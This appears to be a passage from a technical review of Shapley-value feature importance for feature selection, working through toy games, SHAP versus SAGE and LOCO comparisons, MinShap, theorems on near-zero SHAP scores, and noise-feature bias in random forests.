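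### Two small games

Fryer and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with two three-player games. In the taxicab game, the players share a ride, and the homes of players 1 and 2 are on the way to player 3's. The fare is 10 whenever player 3 is in the cab, 7 if player 2 rides without player 3, and 3 if player 1 rides alone.

Each player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds over the six orders in which the players could join. Player 1 adds 3 when joining first, which happens in two of the orders, and nothing otherwise, for a value of $(3 + 3)/6 = 1$. Player 2 adds 7 when joining first, 4 when only player 1 has joined, and nothing once player 3 has joined, for a value of $(7 + 7 + 4)/6 = 3$. Player 3 gets the remaining 6. The values are (1, 3, 6), but player 3 alone earns the full 10.

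If these were features, 1 and 2 would be useless to a model that already had feature 3, yet together they get 40% of the credit. The ranking still puts the best feature first, but it would be a mistake to keep a feature just because its credit is positive.

In the secret-holder game, the ranking order itself is misleading. Player 1 earns nothing alone but knows a secret that raises any team they join to the maximum payoff.

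| Group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| {1} | 0 |
| {2} or {3} | 7 |
| {2, 3} | 7 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 10 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 |

Player 1 adds nothing when joining first and 3 in the other four orders, an average of 2. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable and equally split the remaining 8 from a total of 10, so the Shapley values are (2, 4, 4). The two highest-ranked players, 2 and 3, score 7 together, while either pair that includes player 1 scores 10.

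Calculating these Shapley values exactly required the payoff of every group of features. As Fryer and colleagues point out, anyone who has those payoffs can pick the best group directly, without the Shapley values.

### A redundant feature that ranks first

The same thing can happen with ordinary statistical data. Fryer and colleagues take an example from *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020), by Ma and Tourani, in which three independent features determine an outcome up to some noise, and a fourth feature is another noisy measurement of the same sum:

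$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon, \qquad Z = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + \gamma.$$

The three $X$ features and both noise terms are independent and normal, with variance 4. Once the $X$ features are known, $Z$ is redundant because it adds only its own noise $\gamma$. The $X$ features form the Markov boundary of $Y$, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant.

Let the payoff of a set be $R^2$, the share of the variance of $Y$ that the best prediction from that set explains. The variance of $Y$ is 16 and each $X$ contributes 4, so one, two or three of them explain 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 of it. $Z$ has variance 16 and covariance 12 with $Y$, so $Z$ alone has $R^2 = 12^2/(16 \times 16) = 9/16$.

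When some $X$ features are already present, we can find what $Z$ adds by subtracting them from both $Y$ and $Z$ and measuring how well the remainders match. With $X_1$ present, both remainders have variance 12 and their covariance is 8, so $Z$ explains an additional variance of $8^2/12 = 16/3$. That adds 1/3 to $R^2$, for a total of 7/12. With two $X$ features present, the remainders have variance 8 and covariance 4, so $Z$ explains an additional variance of $4^2/8 = 2$. That adds $2/16 = 1/8$ to $R^2$, for a total of 5/8. With all three present, $Z$ adds nothing.

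The Shapley value of $Z$ is the average of its contributions when it joins first, second, third and last:

$$\phi_Z = \tfrac14\left(\tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac13 + \tfrac18 + 0\right) = \tfrac{49}{192} \approx 0.255.$$

By efficiency, the three $X$ features split the rest of the total 3/4 equally, so each gets $95/576 \approx 0.165$. The redundant feature $Z$ ranks first by a wide margin. The top three features are then $Z$ and two $X$ features, which together explain 0.625 of the variance, while the three $X$ features together explain 0.75.

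It would be too simple to conclude that $Z$ is in the wrong place. With room for only one or two features, $Z$ belongs in the list:

| Features kept | Best set | Its $R^2$ | $R^2$ of the top features by Shapley value | $R^2$ of the $X$ features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $Z$ | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| 2 | $Z$ and one $X$ | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 3 | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 |

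$Z$ is in the best pair of features but not in the best set of three. No single ranking can therefore give the best set at every size, whichever formula produces it, because the top two features in a ranking are always among its top three.

### What SHAP and SAGE made of it

Fryer and colleagues generated a million cases from this example and trained a boosted-tree model on them. Mean absolute SHAP was 1.4 for $Z$ and 1.1 for each $X$, so ranking by it wrongly puts $Z$ first, as the $R^2$ calculation did. SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance among the features, gave $Z$ a score of 1 and each $X$ a score of 4. They concluded that SAGE identifies the right features in this case.

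Much of this difference probably comes from how each method fills in absent features. A perfectly fitted model would predict $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ and ignore $Z$. For that model, interventional SHAP would give $Z$ a mean absolute value of 0 and each $X$ about 1.6, whereas observational SHAP would give $Z$ about 1.21 and each $X$ about 1.15. The reported figures look more like the observational ones.

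SAGE also has observational and interventional versions. The observational version would give $Z$ 4.1 and each $X$ 2.6, which are the $R^2$ values multiplied by 16, and would rank $Z$ first. The interventional version would give $Z$ zero and each $X$ exactly 4, close to what Fryer and colleagues found. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves more generally that, under standard assumptions about the noise, interventional SAGE gives redundant features zero, while observational SAGE can give them nonzero values. An analyst who switches from SHAP to SAGE to avoid this problem should check which version the software computes.

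Another of their experiments uses yes-or-no features with the same structure. The outcome is likely when two features, $X_2$ and $X_3$, have the same value and unlikely when they differ. A third feature, $X_1$, takes four values that encode the combination of $X_2$ and $X_3$, with some errors. The Shapley values for accuracy are 0.22 for $X_1$ and 0.09 for each of the others. The pair $X_2$ and $X_3$ gives 90% accuracy, while $X_1$ with either of them gives 86%. SHAP again ranked $X_1$ first, and SAGE ranked it last. SAGE's order would be a poor guide to the best single feature, though, because $X_1$ alone gives 82% accuracy and either of the others alone gives 52.5%.

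SAGE did fail in the statistical version of the secret-holder game. There the outcome is $2(X_2 + X_3) + 2.2\,X_1(X_2 + X_3)$ plus noise, so $X_1$ affects the outcome only by changing the effects of the other two. Both of the best pairs include $X_1$, but mean absolute SHAP and SAGE each ranked it last. This does little practical damage, because all three features together explain 17.68 units of variance, compared with 8.84 for $X_1$ and either of the others and 8 for $X_2$ and $X_3$, so there is little reason to drop any of them. Fryer and colleagues repeated the simulation for 6,561 combinations of the two coefficients, and the ranking went wrong only in narrow bands of values where the interaction was slightly stronger than the separate effects.

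### Refitting without the feature

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, criticise Shapley importance from the side of statistics. Their alternative is LOCO (leave out covariates), the leave-one-out retraining described earlier. If $\mu$ is the best prediction from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ the best prediction without feature $j$, then

$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(j) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr].$$

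LOCO (leave one covariate out) measures how much squared error increases when you drop a feature and refit the model. That is easy to interpret, but Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. They also question why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in every possible submodel, since most submodels predict badly. A Shapley value based on refitting is a weighted average of LOCO values over those submodels, and estimating it accurately can take thousands of refits. SHAP avoids these refits because it explains one trained model.

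Some statisticians had recommended Shapley values as a solution to correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree, and give four cases of a linear model in which they measure the importance of $X_1$. With ten features of variance 1 and coefficients of 0 or 1, the results are:

| Coefficient of $X_1$ | Coefficient of the other nine | Features | LOCO for $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
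| 1 | 0 | independent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | identical | 0 | 8.1 |

The last figure is a tenth of the total variance of 81. Verdinelli and Wasserman give a larger value, $\gamma^2 d^2$ for $d$ features with coefficient $\gamma$, but this violates the efficiency axiom because the shares would add up to more than the variance being explained. Even with the corrected value, their point holds that a feature with no coefficient of its own can get substantial credit.

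Whether this credit is a mistake depends on the purpose. If all ten features are identical, $X_1$ predicts the outcome as well as any of them, so someone who has to measure just one could choose it. LOCO gives all ten features a zero, so an analyst who dropped every feature with a zero would have no features left. In the secret-holder game, LOCO gives (3, 0, 0), which identifies player 1 as essential, but removing both of the other players leaves player 1 with a payoff of 0. LOCO therefore has to be recalculated after each removal.

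Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the effect of correlation on LOCO as a distortion. In a linear model, LOCO is the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. If the outcome is BMI, scaled to have a variance of 1, and weight correlates with it at 0.9, BMI's LOCO is 0.19. They recommend dividing by the unpredictable variance, which gives the squared coefficient, 1. For selection, 0.19 is the useful number because it is how much the mean squared error rises when an analyst drops BMI and keeps weight.

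They also consider a decorrelated LOCO, the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the others. They call this correction "a Faustian bargain" because estimating it requires evaluating the model on combinations of features that rarely or never occur, which made the estimate far too small in one of their simulations. Ordinary LOCO can also be underestimated. Standard random forests did this in a simulation with 21 features, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to its residuals, largely fixed the problem, though the true relationship in that simulation was linear.

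Two later papers respond to this work. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), by Du, Roeder and Wasserman, continues the effort to remove correlation. It transforms the features into independent ones, measures their importance and maps the result back to the original features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* reports that removing correlation can raise the scores of irrelevant features and lead to many false discoveries.

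It also argues that whether correlation distorts LOCO depends on the purpose. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house overlap, which lowers both scores. That may suit someone who wants each feature's unique contribution to a price prediction, but it may not suit someone who only wants to know which features are useful for predicting the price, since both are useful. The paper proposes a single minimal axiom, that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. LOCO satisfies this axiom, but the observational Shapley value does not. If two features correlate at 0.6 and the outcome depends on only one of them, the Shapley formula still assigns 18% of the explained variance to the other.

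The paper also gives a way to estimate LOCO without refitting. The analyst keeps the trained model, replaces each person's value of a feature with a random draw from its distribution given that person's other features, and halves the resulting increase in squared error. With an ideal model, the result equals LOCO. The hard part is then estimating the conditional distribution, as in observational SHAP.

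### Taking the minimum instead of the average

MinShap, the method that replaces Shapley's average with a minimum, aims at redundancy directly. Zheng and Raskutti sample a number of random orders, add the features one at a time in each order, and refit the model after every addition. For each feature they take the smallest gain in any order. They keep the feature if that gain exceeds

$$t_j = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_j^2},$$

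where $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the estimated variance of the gain and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false positives. At 5%, the smallest gain must be at least 2.4 standard errors above zero.

The guarantee depends on sampling enough orders. A redundant feature reveals itself only when it joins after the features that make it redundant. If there are $s$ important features, a random order places it after all of them with probability $1/(s+1)$, so at least one of $K$ orders does so with probability

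$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s+1}\right)^{K}.$$

With eight important features, 50 random orders give a 99.7% chance that a redundant feature comes after all eight at least once, but eight orders give only a 61% chance. This is the worst case, because a feature may become redundant after fewer than eight others.

More orders also make it easier to lose a useful feature, because the feature has to pass the test in every order. If it passes each test with probability 0.99 and the tests are independent, it passes all 50 only about 60% of the time. Zheng and Raskutti found this trade-off in their simulations. With 3,000 cases, 20 features and 50 orders, MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO, which kept too many irrelevant ones. It was also more accurate than the lasso and a correlation test, which checks whether a feature and the outcome are still correlated after removing from each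 what the other features explain. With small samples, LOCO and the correlation test did better than MinShap. MinShap also got worse as the number of important features grew.

MinShap was similarly strict on real data. On 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements, a boosted-tree model predicted quality about as well with MinShap's four features as with the other methods' selections. On California house prices, a random forest had a squared error of 0.346 with MinShap's three features, 9% higher than the 0.316 with the correlation test's seven. For 442 diabetes patients, MinShap typically kept two of ten features, and the random forest's error was 13% higher than with the correlation test's six.

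Zheng and Raskutti offer a looser rule for such cases, which requires a feature to pass most of its tests instead of all. In several simulations, they chose the number of required passes that gave the highest F1 score, which compares the selected features with the true ones. The true features are unknown in a real analysis, so the looser rule probably does less well in practice.

MinShap also assumes that the outcome does not cause any of the features. This is a serious restriction in medicine, where many features are symptoms. For example, both diabetes and working outdoors in the heat cause thirst. If outdoor work is unrelated to diabetes, it predicts nothing on its own, so its smallest gain is zero and MinShap would discard it. But it is useful to a doctor who knows that a patient is thirsty, because the heat may explain the thirst. The Rwandan screening data consist largely of symptoms,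 so they do not fit the assumption.

### The ranking as a first screen

Most careful analysts use a SHAP ranking only to order the candidate features, then refit the model on lists of different lengths and compare the results on validation data. With 16 features, this takes 16 models instead of one for every possible subset. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that their toy examples are too general to determine how useful any particular selection procedure is in practice. *A Principled Approach* also accepts that a ranking may work well when the goal is prediction and nobody needs a guarantee about individual features.

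Refitting would catch the worst errors in all the small examples above. In the taxicab game, the top player alone already scores 10, so the analyst stops at one. In the secret-holder game, the lists score 7, 7 and 10, so the third player is needed. In the example with $Z$, $R^2$ rises from 0.563 to 0.583, 0.625 and 0.75, so the analyst keeps all four features. That set predicts as well as possible but contains one redundant feature.

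The analyst can then find and remove the extra feature by dropping each remaining one in turn and refitting, which is LOCO applied to a short list. In the four refits, dropping $Z$ does not affect performance, while dropping any one $X$ worsens it by 0.125. It is reasonable to use SHAP to cut a long list and LOCO to trim the short one, because LOCO on thousands of features would need thousands of models.

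Refitting along a ranking is only a partial defence, because it tests only lists that start at the top. In the example with $Z$, every such list contains $Z$, so the analyst never tests the best set of three features unless they try leaving out a high-ranked one. This matters most when something outside the model fixes the length of the list, as the Rwandan workshop did when it asked for ten questions. Retraining on the top ten shows how well those ten perform, but there are 8,008 ways to choose ten features from 16, and another set may be better. Swapping a few features near the cut-off is a partial check that takes little compute.

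Groups of near-copies can also make an analyst stop adding features too early. Suppose ten copies of one measurement together explain 50% of the variance, an unrelated feature explains 10%, and another explains 4%. With $R^2$ as the payoff, the Shapley values are 5% for each copy, 10% and 4%. Taken in rank order, the first feature explains 10%, the first two explain 60%, and the next nine add nothing. An analyst who stops when performance levels off will miss the last feature, although one copy and the two unrelated features would explain 64%. Removing highly correlated features first, as Gao and colleagues did in their study of infections, prevents the most obvious cases. A feature such as $Z$ can still pass this filter, because it correlates at only 0.5 with each $X$ and is redundant only given all three.

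If an analyst uses a ranking to cut 5,000 features to 50 before refitting, a feature ranked 300th is lost even if a refit would have revealed its value. Small validation sets also limit refitting, because they can't distinguish between feature lists with similar scores.

Refitting also helps little when the list of features is itself the result. The three $X$ features explain 75% of the variance with or without $Z$, so comparing how the two lists perform gives a biologist no reason to think that $Z$ contributes anything or that it should be left out of the findings. To decide whether to include $Z$, the biologist needs a test of redundancy for each feature.

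## When a SHAP value near zero justifies dropping a feature

Dropping features with a low mean absolute SHAP assumes that the model hardly uses them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether this assumption holds for interventional SHAP. They define a feature as safe to discard if the model gives the same output for any two cases that differ only in that feature. Whether a feature meets this definition in one fitted model is a narrower question than whether a retrained model would need it.

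### A feature that scores zero and decides every prediction

Their counterexample has two features whose values always fall on a ring in the plane. The model's output changes with feature 1 on the ring, yet feature 1's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point there. They found this function with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program constrained feature 1's SHAP value to zero wherever there were data and maximized the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in feature 1.

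A smaller case of the same kind can be checked by hand. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be low, middle or high, and that only four kinds of people exist, all equally common. Each kind is high or low on one feature and middle on the other. The model gives these outputs, with brackets around the combinations that nobody has:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ middle | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ high | (0) | 2/3 | (0) |
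| $x_1$ middle | 1/2 | (1/2) | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ low | (1) | 1/3 | (1) |

For the people who exist, the output depends on $x_1$ alone. The average prediction is 1/2. For someone who is high on $x_1$ and middle on $x_2$, adding $x_1$ first lowers the expected output by 1/6, to 1/3, because SHAP fills in $x_2$ from its overall distribution, in which half the values are "middle". Adding $x_1$ after $x_2$ raises the expected output by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. The SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, which is zero. The same cancellation happens for people who are low on $x_1$, and for everyone else both contributions are zero.

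The mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore 0, while that of $x_2$ is 1/12. An analyst who relied on these scores would drop $x_1$ and keep $x_2$, even though every real prediction depends only on $x_1$.

Interventional SHAP can give a useful feature a score near zero because of how it fills in absent features. To score $x_1$, it runs the model on inputs describing people who are high on both features, though no such people exist. The training data don't constrain the model's output for these inputs, so the output can take whatever value hides the feature's effect. Researchers have deliberately exploited this weakness to make an unfair model look fair. An ordinary trained model is unlikely to cancel a feature's effect exactly by accident, but partial cancellation would be enough to push a useful feature's score below the cut-off.

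### Scoring on shuffled data

The fix is to compute SHAP values on the impossible combinations as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own range and frequencies but is independent of all the others. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data matrix separately, so that each row mixes values from different people. The analyst then gives the shuffled matrix to unmodified SHAP software, both as the cases to explain and as the background data, and averages the absolute SHAP values as usual.

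A feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended data if and only if the model does not depend on that feature anywhere on those data. Such a feature is safe to remove, and because the extended data include every real combination of feature values, this holds for real cases too.

In the small example, shuffling creates people who are high on both features, and $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −1/3 for them. Its mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data is 1/12, so it no longer looks useless. But $x_2$ also scores 1/12, although the model doesn't need it to make predictions for real people. Averaging over shuffled data protects against deleting a feature that the model uses, but it also keeps some features that the model uses only for combinations of values that don't occur in the real data.

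### Why zero everywhere is enough

The SHAP value of feature $i$ is $A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ is the weighted average of the model's expected output over all groups of features that include $i$, and $B_i f$ is the same average with $i$ removed from each group. $B_i f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$, because every term averages over it. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$, so $A_i f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$ either.

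We still need to show that the same is true of the model $f$. One term in $A_i f$ is the expected output with all $d$ features present, which is $f$ itself, weighted by $1/d$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the other terms can never cancel this one, so no two models share the same $A_i f$. Averaging a model that ignores feature $i$ gives another model that ignores it, and every model that ignores feature $i$ can be produced this way. So if $A_i f$ ignores feature $i$, $f$ must ignore it too.

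The claim about cancellation is the difficult part because, when features are correlated, averaging out one group and then another can give a different result than averaging them out in the opposite order. The proof handles this with Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that deals with operations whose order matters.

### How small is small enough

Real scores are seldom exactly zero, so the practical question is what a small one guarantees. Suppose that the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and that feature $i$ has a mean absolute SHAP of at most $\varepsilon$ on the extended data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function $g$, which does not use feature $i$, satisfies

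$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation is over the extended data.

This guarantee is weak for models of ordinary size. A function that outputs 1/2 for everyone uses no features, and its mean squared difference from $f$ is at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. With 20 features, $\varepsilon$ must be under about 0.0006, and with 100 features, under 0.000025. Analysts routinely drop features with much larger scores.

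The proof contains a better bound than the theorem. Reversing the averaging can magnify a function by a factor of at most $d$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i(X)^2\bigr].$$

The theorem then replaces the squared SHAP value with the absolute one, which is never smaller because SHAP values here lie between −1 and 1. This makes the bound much looser for small scores. If a feature's SHAP values are all 0.001 in size and there are 20 features, the theorem allows a mean squared difference of 0.4, which is useless. The squared version allows 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical difference in predictions of 0.02. It is therefore better to average the squared SHAP values when using the result.

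The factor $d$ can't be removed in general. Take 20 independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time, and a model that outputs 1 if the number of yeses is even and 0 if it is odd. Every prediction differs from the average of 1/2 by 1/2, and by symmetry this difference is split equally among the 20 features, so every SHAP value is 0.025 in size. Yet if any one feature is dropped, the best prediction is 1/2 for every input.

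Most models are not like this. If a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most $k$ features, and the features are independent, $k$ can replace $d$ in the squared bound, because SHAP splits the credit for each interaction equally among the features in it. A boosted model with trees three levels deep has $k = 3$, provided the SHAP values explain the sum of the trees and not the probability computed from it.

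KernelSHAP only approximates SHAP values, and nobody had proved how close it comes, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a bound for KernelSHAP directly. If the columns are shuffled and the mean absolute KernelSHAP value is at most $\varepsilon$, the mean squared difference is below $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the scores from a finite sample and the scores KernelSHAP would converge to with unlimited data. They cite work by Covert and Lee indicating that $\eta$ is small in practice. But the bound also multiplies $\eta$ by $d^2$, so with 20 features an $\eta$ of 0.001 is enough to make the guarantee empty even if the measured score is zero.

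### From shuffled data to a real decision

Both bounds average over shuffled data, and realistic rows may be a tiny part of that data. Suppose ten yes-or-no features always agree with one another, with "yes" as common as "no". After shuffling, only one row in 512 has ten matching answers. A mean squared difference of 0.0004 over all the rows could then come entirely from the realistic ones, where it would average about 0.2. Strong correlation is the reason for shuffling, but it also weakens the approximate guarantee. The result for scores of exactly zero avoids this problem because it holds at every point separately.

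The result also concerns the fitted model's output, not its accuracy. The function $g$ is an averaged version of the old model, not a new model trained without the feature. If $g$ stays close to $f$ on real cases, the analyst can drop the feature and lose little of the model's existing accuracy. But a low score can't show whether the model failed to use a useful feature, as the random forests did with the coin-flip pattern.

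A more direct way to check a single feature is to replace its value in each real case with many values drawn from its column, average the model's outputs for each case, and compare the averages with the original predictions. The averages don't use the feature's actual value, so if they match the predictions, the analyst already has a model that works without the feature. With 1,000 cases and 100 draws per case, this takes 100,000 predictions per feature, and the result applies to real cases with no factor of $d^2$. In the small example, the averaged prediction for someone high on $x_1$ and middle on $x_2$ is 1/2 instead of 2/3, so the check detects that the model uses $x_1$. Like shuffling, the check can wrongly suggest that a feature is needed, as it would for $x_2$.

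Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features. They write that "there exist other better methods for doing so" and that they aimed to make an existing practice sound. They also found that scientists are cautious about dropping features this way. In the ten published studies they list, researchers usually used SHAP to choose features for closer study, such as the top 20 of 48 in a study of physiological age or the top 4 of 32 in one of wastewater treatment. A false zero would do harm there too by keeping an influential feature off the list.

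### Relevance to a single prediction

In a series of papers that began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values give misleading importance scores. Their examples assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely, so the misleading scores can't come from impossible combinations.

The argument depends on a logical definition of relevance, which applies to one prediction at a time. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees it, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

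The simplest example is in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). Two yes-or-no features determine the output, which is 3 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0 if $x_2 = 0$ and 4 if $x_2 = 1$. When both features are 1, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output of 3, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average output is 2.5 with neither feature known, 3 with only $x_1$ known, 3.5 with only $x_2$ known, and 3 with both known. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the average by 0.5 and revealing it second lowers the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant $x_2$ gets 0.5.

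This example is less damaging than it looks because the calculation averages the class labels 0, 3 and 4 as if class 4 were greater than class 3. If we explain the probability of class 3 instead, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0, as the logical definition requires.

That reply doesn't work for models that output only 0 or 1. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree with four features. It can be read as an alert that goes off when a patient takes a certain drug and exactly one of three others that interact with it. For a patient who takes the drug and none of the other three, the alert stays off, and it would stay off without the drug too, so the drug is irrelevant. Yet the drug has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

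The high score still has a sensible meaning. Before we know about the other three drugs, learning that the patient takes the first one doubles the chance of an alert from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley formula includes this effect, whereas the logical definition depends only on what would guarantee or change the final answer. The high score is also appropriate for feature selection, because without that feature the model could not tell which patients with exactly one of the other drugs need an alert.

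Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, at least one of the 16 inputs gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero value, and in 11.90%, at least one gives a relevant feature zero. When each input is counted separately, a relevant feature gets zero in about 4% of cases, and an irrelevant one outranks a relevant one in about 10%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, but not that they are common. For five features, its lower bound on the number of functions that give a relevant feature zero is 14, out of more than four billion.

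They also tested a published diagnostic decision tree with nine features, in which irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%). The inputs were every possible combination of feature values, not patients, so a clinic would not see that rate. On actual rows from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explaining models are "fundamentally flawed". NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, and they encourage people to read the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Some critics question the definition of relevance, and Marques-Silva and Huang reply that it has been standard in logic-based reasoning since the 1990s. But that doesn't show that an importance score should follow it. Shapley's axioms don't require a zero for the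 drug in the alert example, because the drug adds something to several groups. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé et al., 2025) takes a more conciliatory approach and redefines the payoff so that Shapley values avoid all the known bad cases, with a negligible effect on computing time.

The two definitions agree on which features can be dropped. If a model depends on a feature, there are two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different outputs, and the feature is relevant to both predictions. A feature is therefore irrelevant to every prediction exactly when the model ignores it. By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem, this is also exactly when its SHAP value is zero at every possible input. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ scores zero when both features are 1, but its mean absolute SHAP value over all four inputs is 0.5. A zero for one person, such as a rejected loan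 applicant, doesn't show that the feature played no part in that person's result, and it doesn't justify removing the feature from the model.

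## Noise features that score well on the training data

A useless feature can also get a high SHAP value, because a flexible model can use random numbers to fit its training outcomes. In the experiment by Molnar and colleagues described in the background section, boosted trees fit the training data using 20 columns of noise. An analyst who kept the top five features by SHAP would have kept only noise, even though the SHAP values explained the model accurately.

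### How a tree fits random numbers

Tree-growing software starts with all the training cases in one group. It splits the group at the feature and cut-off that best separate the outcomes, then does the same within each new group. A yes-or-no feature can split a group in only one way, but a serial number, which is different for every case, can split it between any two neighbouring cases, so it has many more chances to separate the outcomes by luck.

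Luck matters more as the groups get smaller. Suppose that half the people in a group are ill. The chance that a single split on a random feature separates the ill from the healthy perfectly is:

| People in the group | Random serial number | Random yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 33% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |

Random forests usually grow deep trees that end in very small groups, so they contain many splits that fit the training data only by chance. When such a split uses the serial number, predictions for new people depend on that number, so SHAP gives it credit.

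Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, worked out how much impurity importance noise features can collect this way. Let $n$ be the number of cases, $p$ the number of features, $d$ the maximum depth of the trees and $m$ the minimum number of cases in a leaf (a final group). Even for the worst possible tree, the expected total importance of all the noise features is at most

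$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

for some constant $C$. They also proved a lower bound proportional to $\log p / m$ for outcomes that are pure noise, so the worst case really does depend on leaf size. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the useful ones. The result suggests growing trees with larger leaves, or counting only the splits near the top, which for 1,000 cases means roughly the first five levels.

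The theorem applies only to impurity importance. A split never increases impurity on the training data, so the gains from lucky splits can only add up. SHAP values can be positive or negative, so the contributions of lucky splits in different trees partly cancel before the analyst takes absolute values. This makes SHAP less likely than impurity importance to overrate noise features, but it can still do so.

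### A passenger ID that seems to predict survival

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. SHAP gave the ID substantial importance. The scores barely changed when he shuffled the IDs, which suggests that they did not reflect real information in the IDs, such as an ordering by ticket class. Permutation importance, which for forests is usually computed on the training cases that a given tree did not see (out-of-bag cases), correctly showed that the ID was useless.

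He then simulated datasets of 120 cases with five predictors. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of them was related to the outcome, so a fair score should have been similar for all five. SHAP and impurity importance both strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. The 20-category predictor had only six cases per category on average, so the outcome rate in a category could easily differ from the overall rate by chance.

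In a second version, the two-category predictor did affect the outcome, which occurred in 35% of one group and 65% of the other. Impurity importance still gave it the lowest average score of the five. SHAP did somewhat better but was still strongly biased toward predictors with many values. Ranking by either score could lead an analyst to drop the only useful feature.

The advantage of features with many distinct values also affects selection methods that compare real features with random ones. Boruta makes a shuffled copy of every feature and compares each real feature with the best-scoring copy. Each copy has as many distinct values as its original, so a yes-or-no feature may have to beat a copy with many values. Powershap's random column has a different value for every case, which gives it an advantage over a useful feature with only two values.

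### Five useful features among fifty

Li and colleagues designed a harder test, which Loecher reused. It has 1,000 cases and 50 independent features, and the $j$th feature takes $j+1$ values. Five of the first ten features affect a yes-or-no outcome, and the other 45 are noise. The noise features therefore tend to have many more values than the useful ones, which is the worst situation for impurity importance. The signal is also weak, because even a case with the highest value on all five useful features has only a 73% chance of a "yes".

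An AUROC can measure how well a score separates the two kinds of feature. Here it is the probability that a random useful feature scores higher than a random noise feature. Loecher grew forests of 100 deep trees, repeated the test 100 times and reported these averages. The last column converts each AUROC into the number of noise features that outrank a useful one on average:

| Score | AUROC | Noise features ranked higher, out of 45 |
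|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 | 41 |
| SHAP on in-bag cases | 0.56 | 20 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | 16 |
| SHAP on all training cases | 0.66 | 15 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag cases | 0.73 | 12 |
| Best corrected impurity score | 0.92 | 4 |

In-bag cases are the ones that a tree trained on. With SHAP values from those cases alone, the ranking was little better than chance.

The best corrected score redefines impurity. For yes-or-no outcomes, the new impurity is the probability that a random in-bag case and a random out-of-bag case from the same group have different outcomes. A split that looks good by chance makes the in-bag groups purer but leaves the out-of-bag cases as mixed as before, so on average this probability doesn't fall. Loecher showed that this measure is equivalent to one proposed by Zhou and Hooker. It scored 0.78, and multiplying the impurity by $N/(N-1)$, where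 $N$ is the group size, raised the score to 0.92. The factor is larger for small groups, so it probably helps by pushing the scores of noise features below zero.

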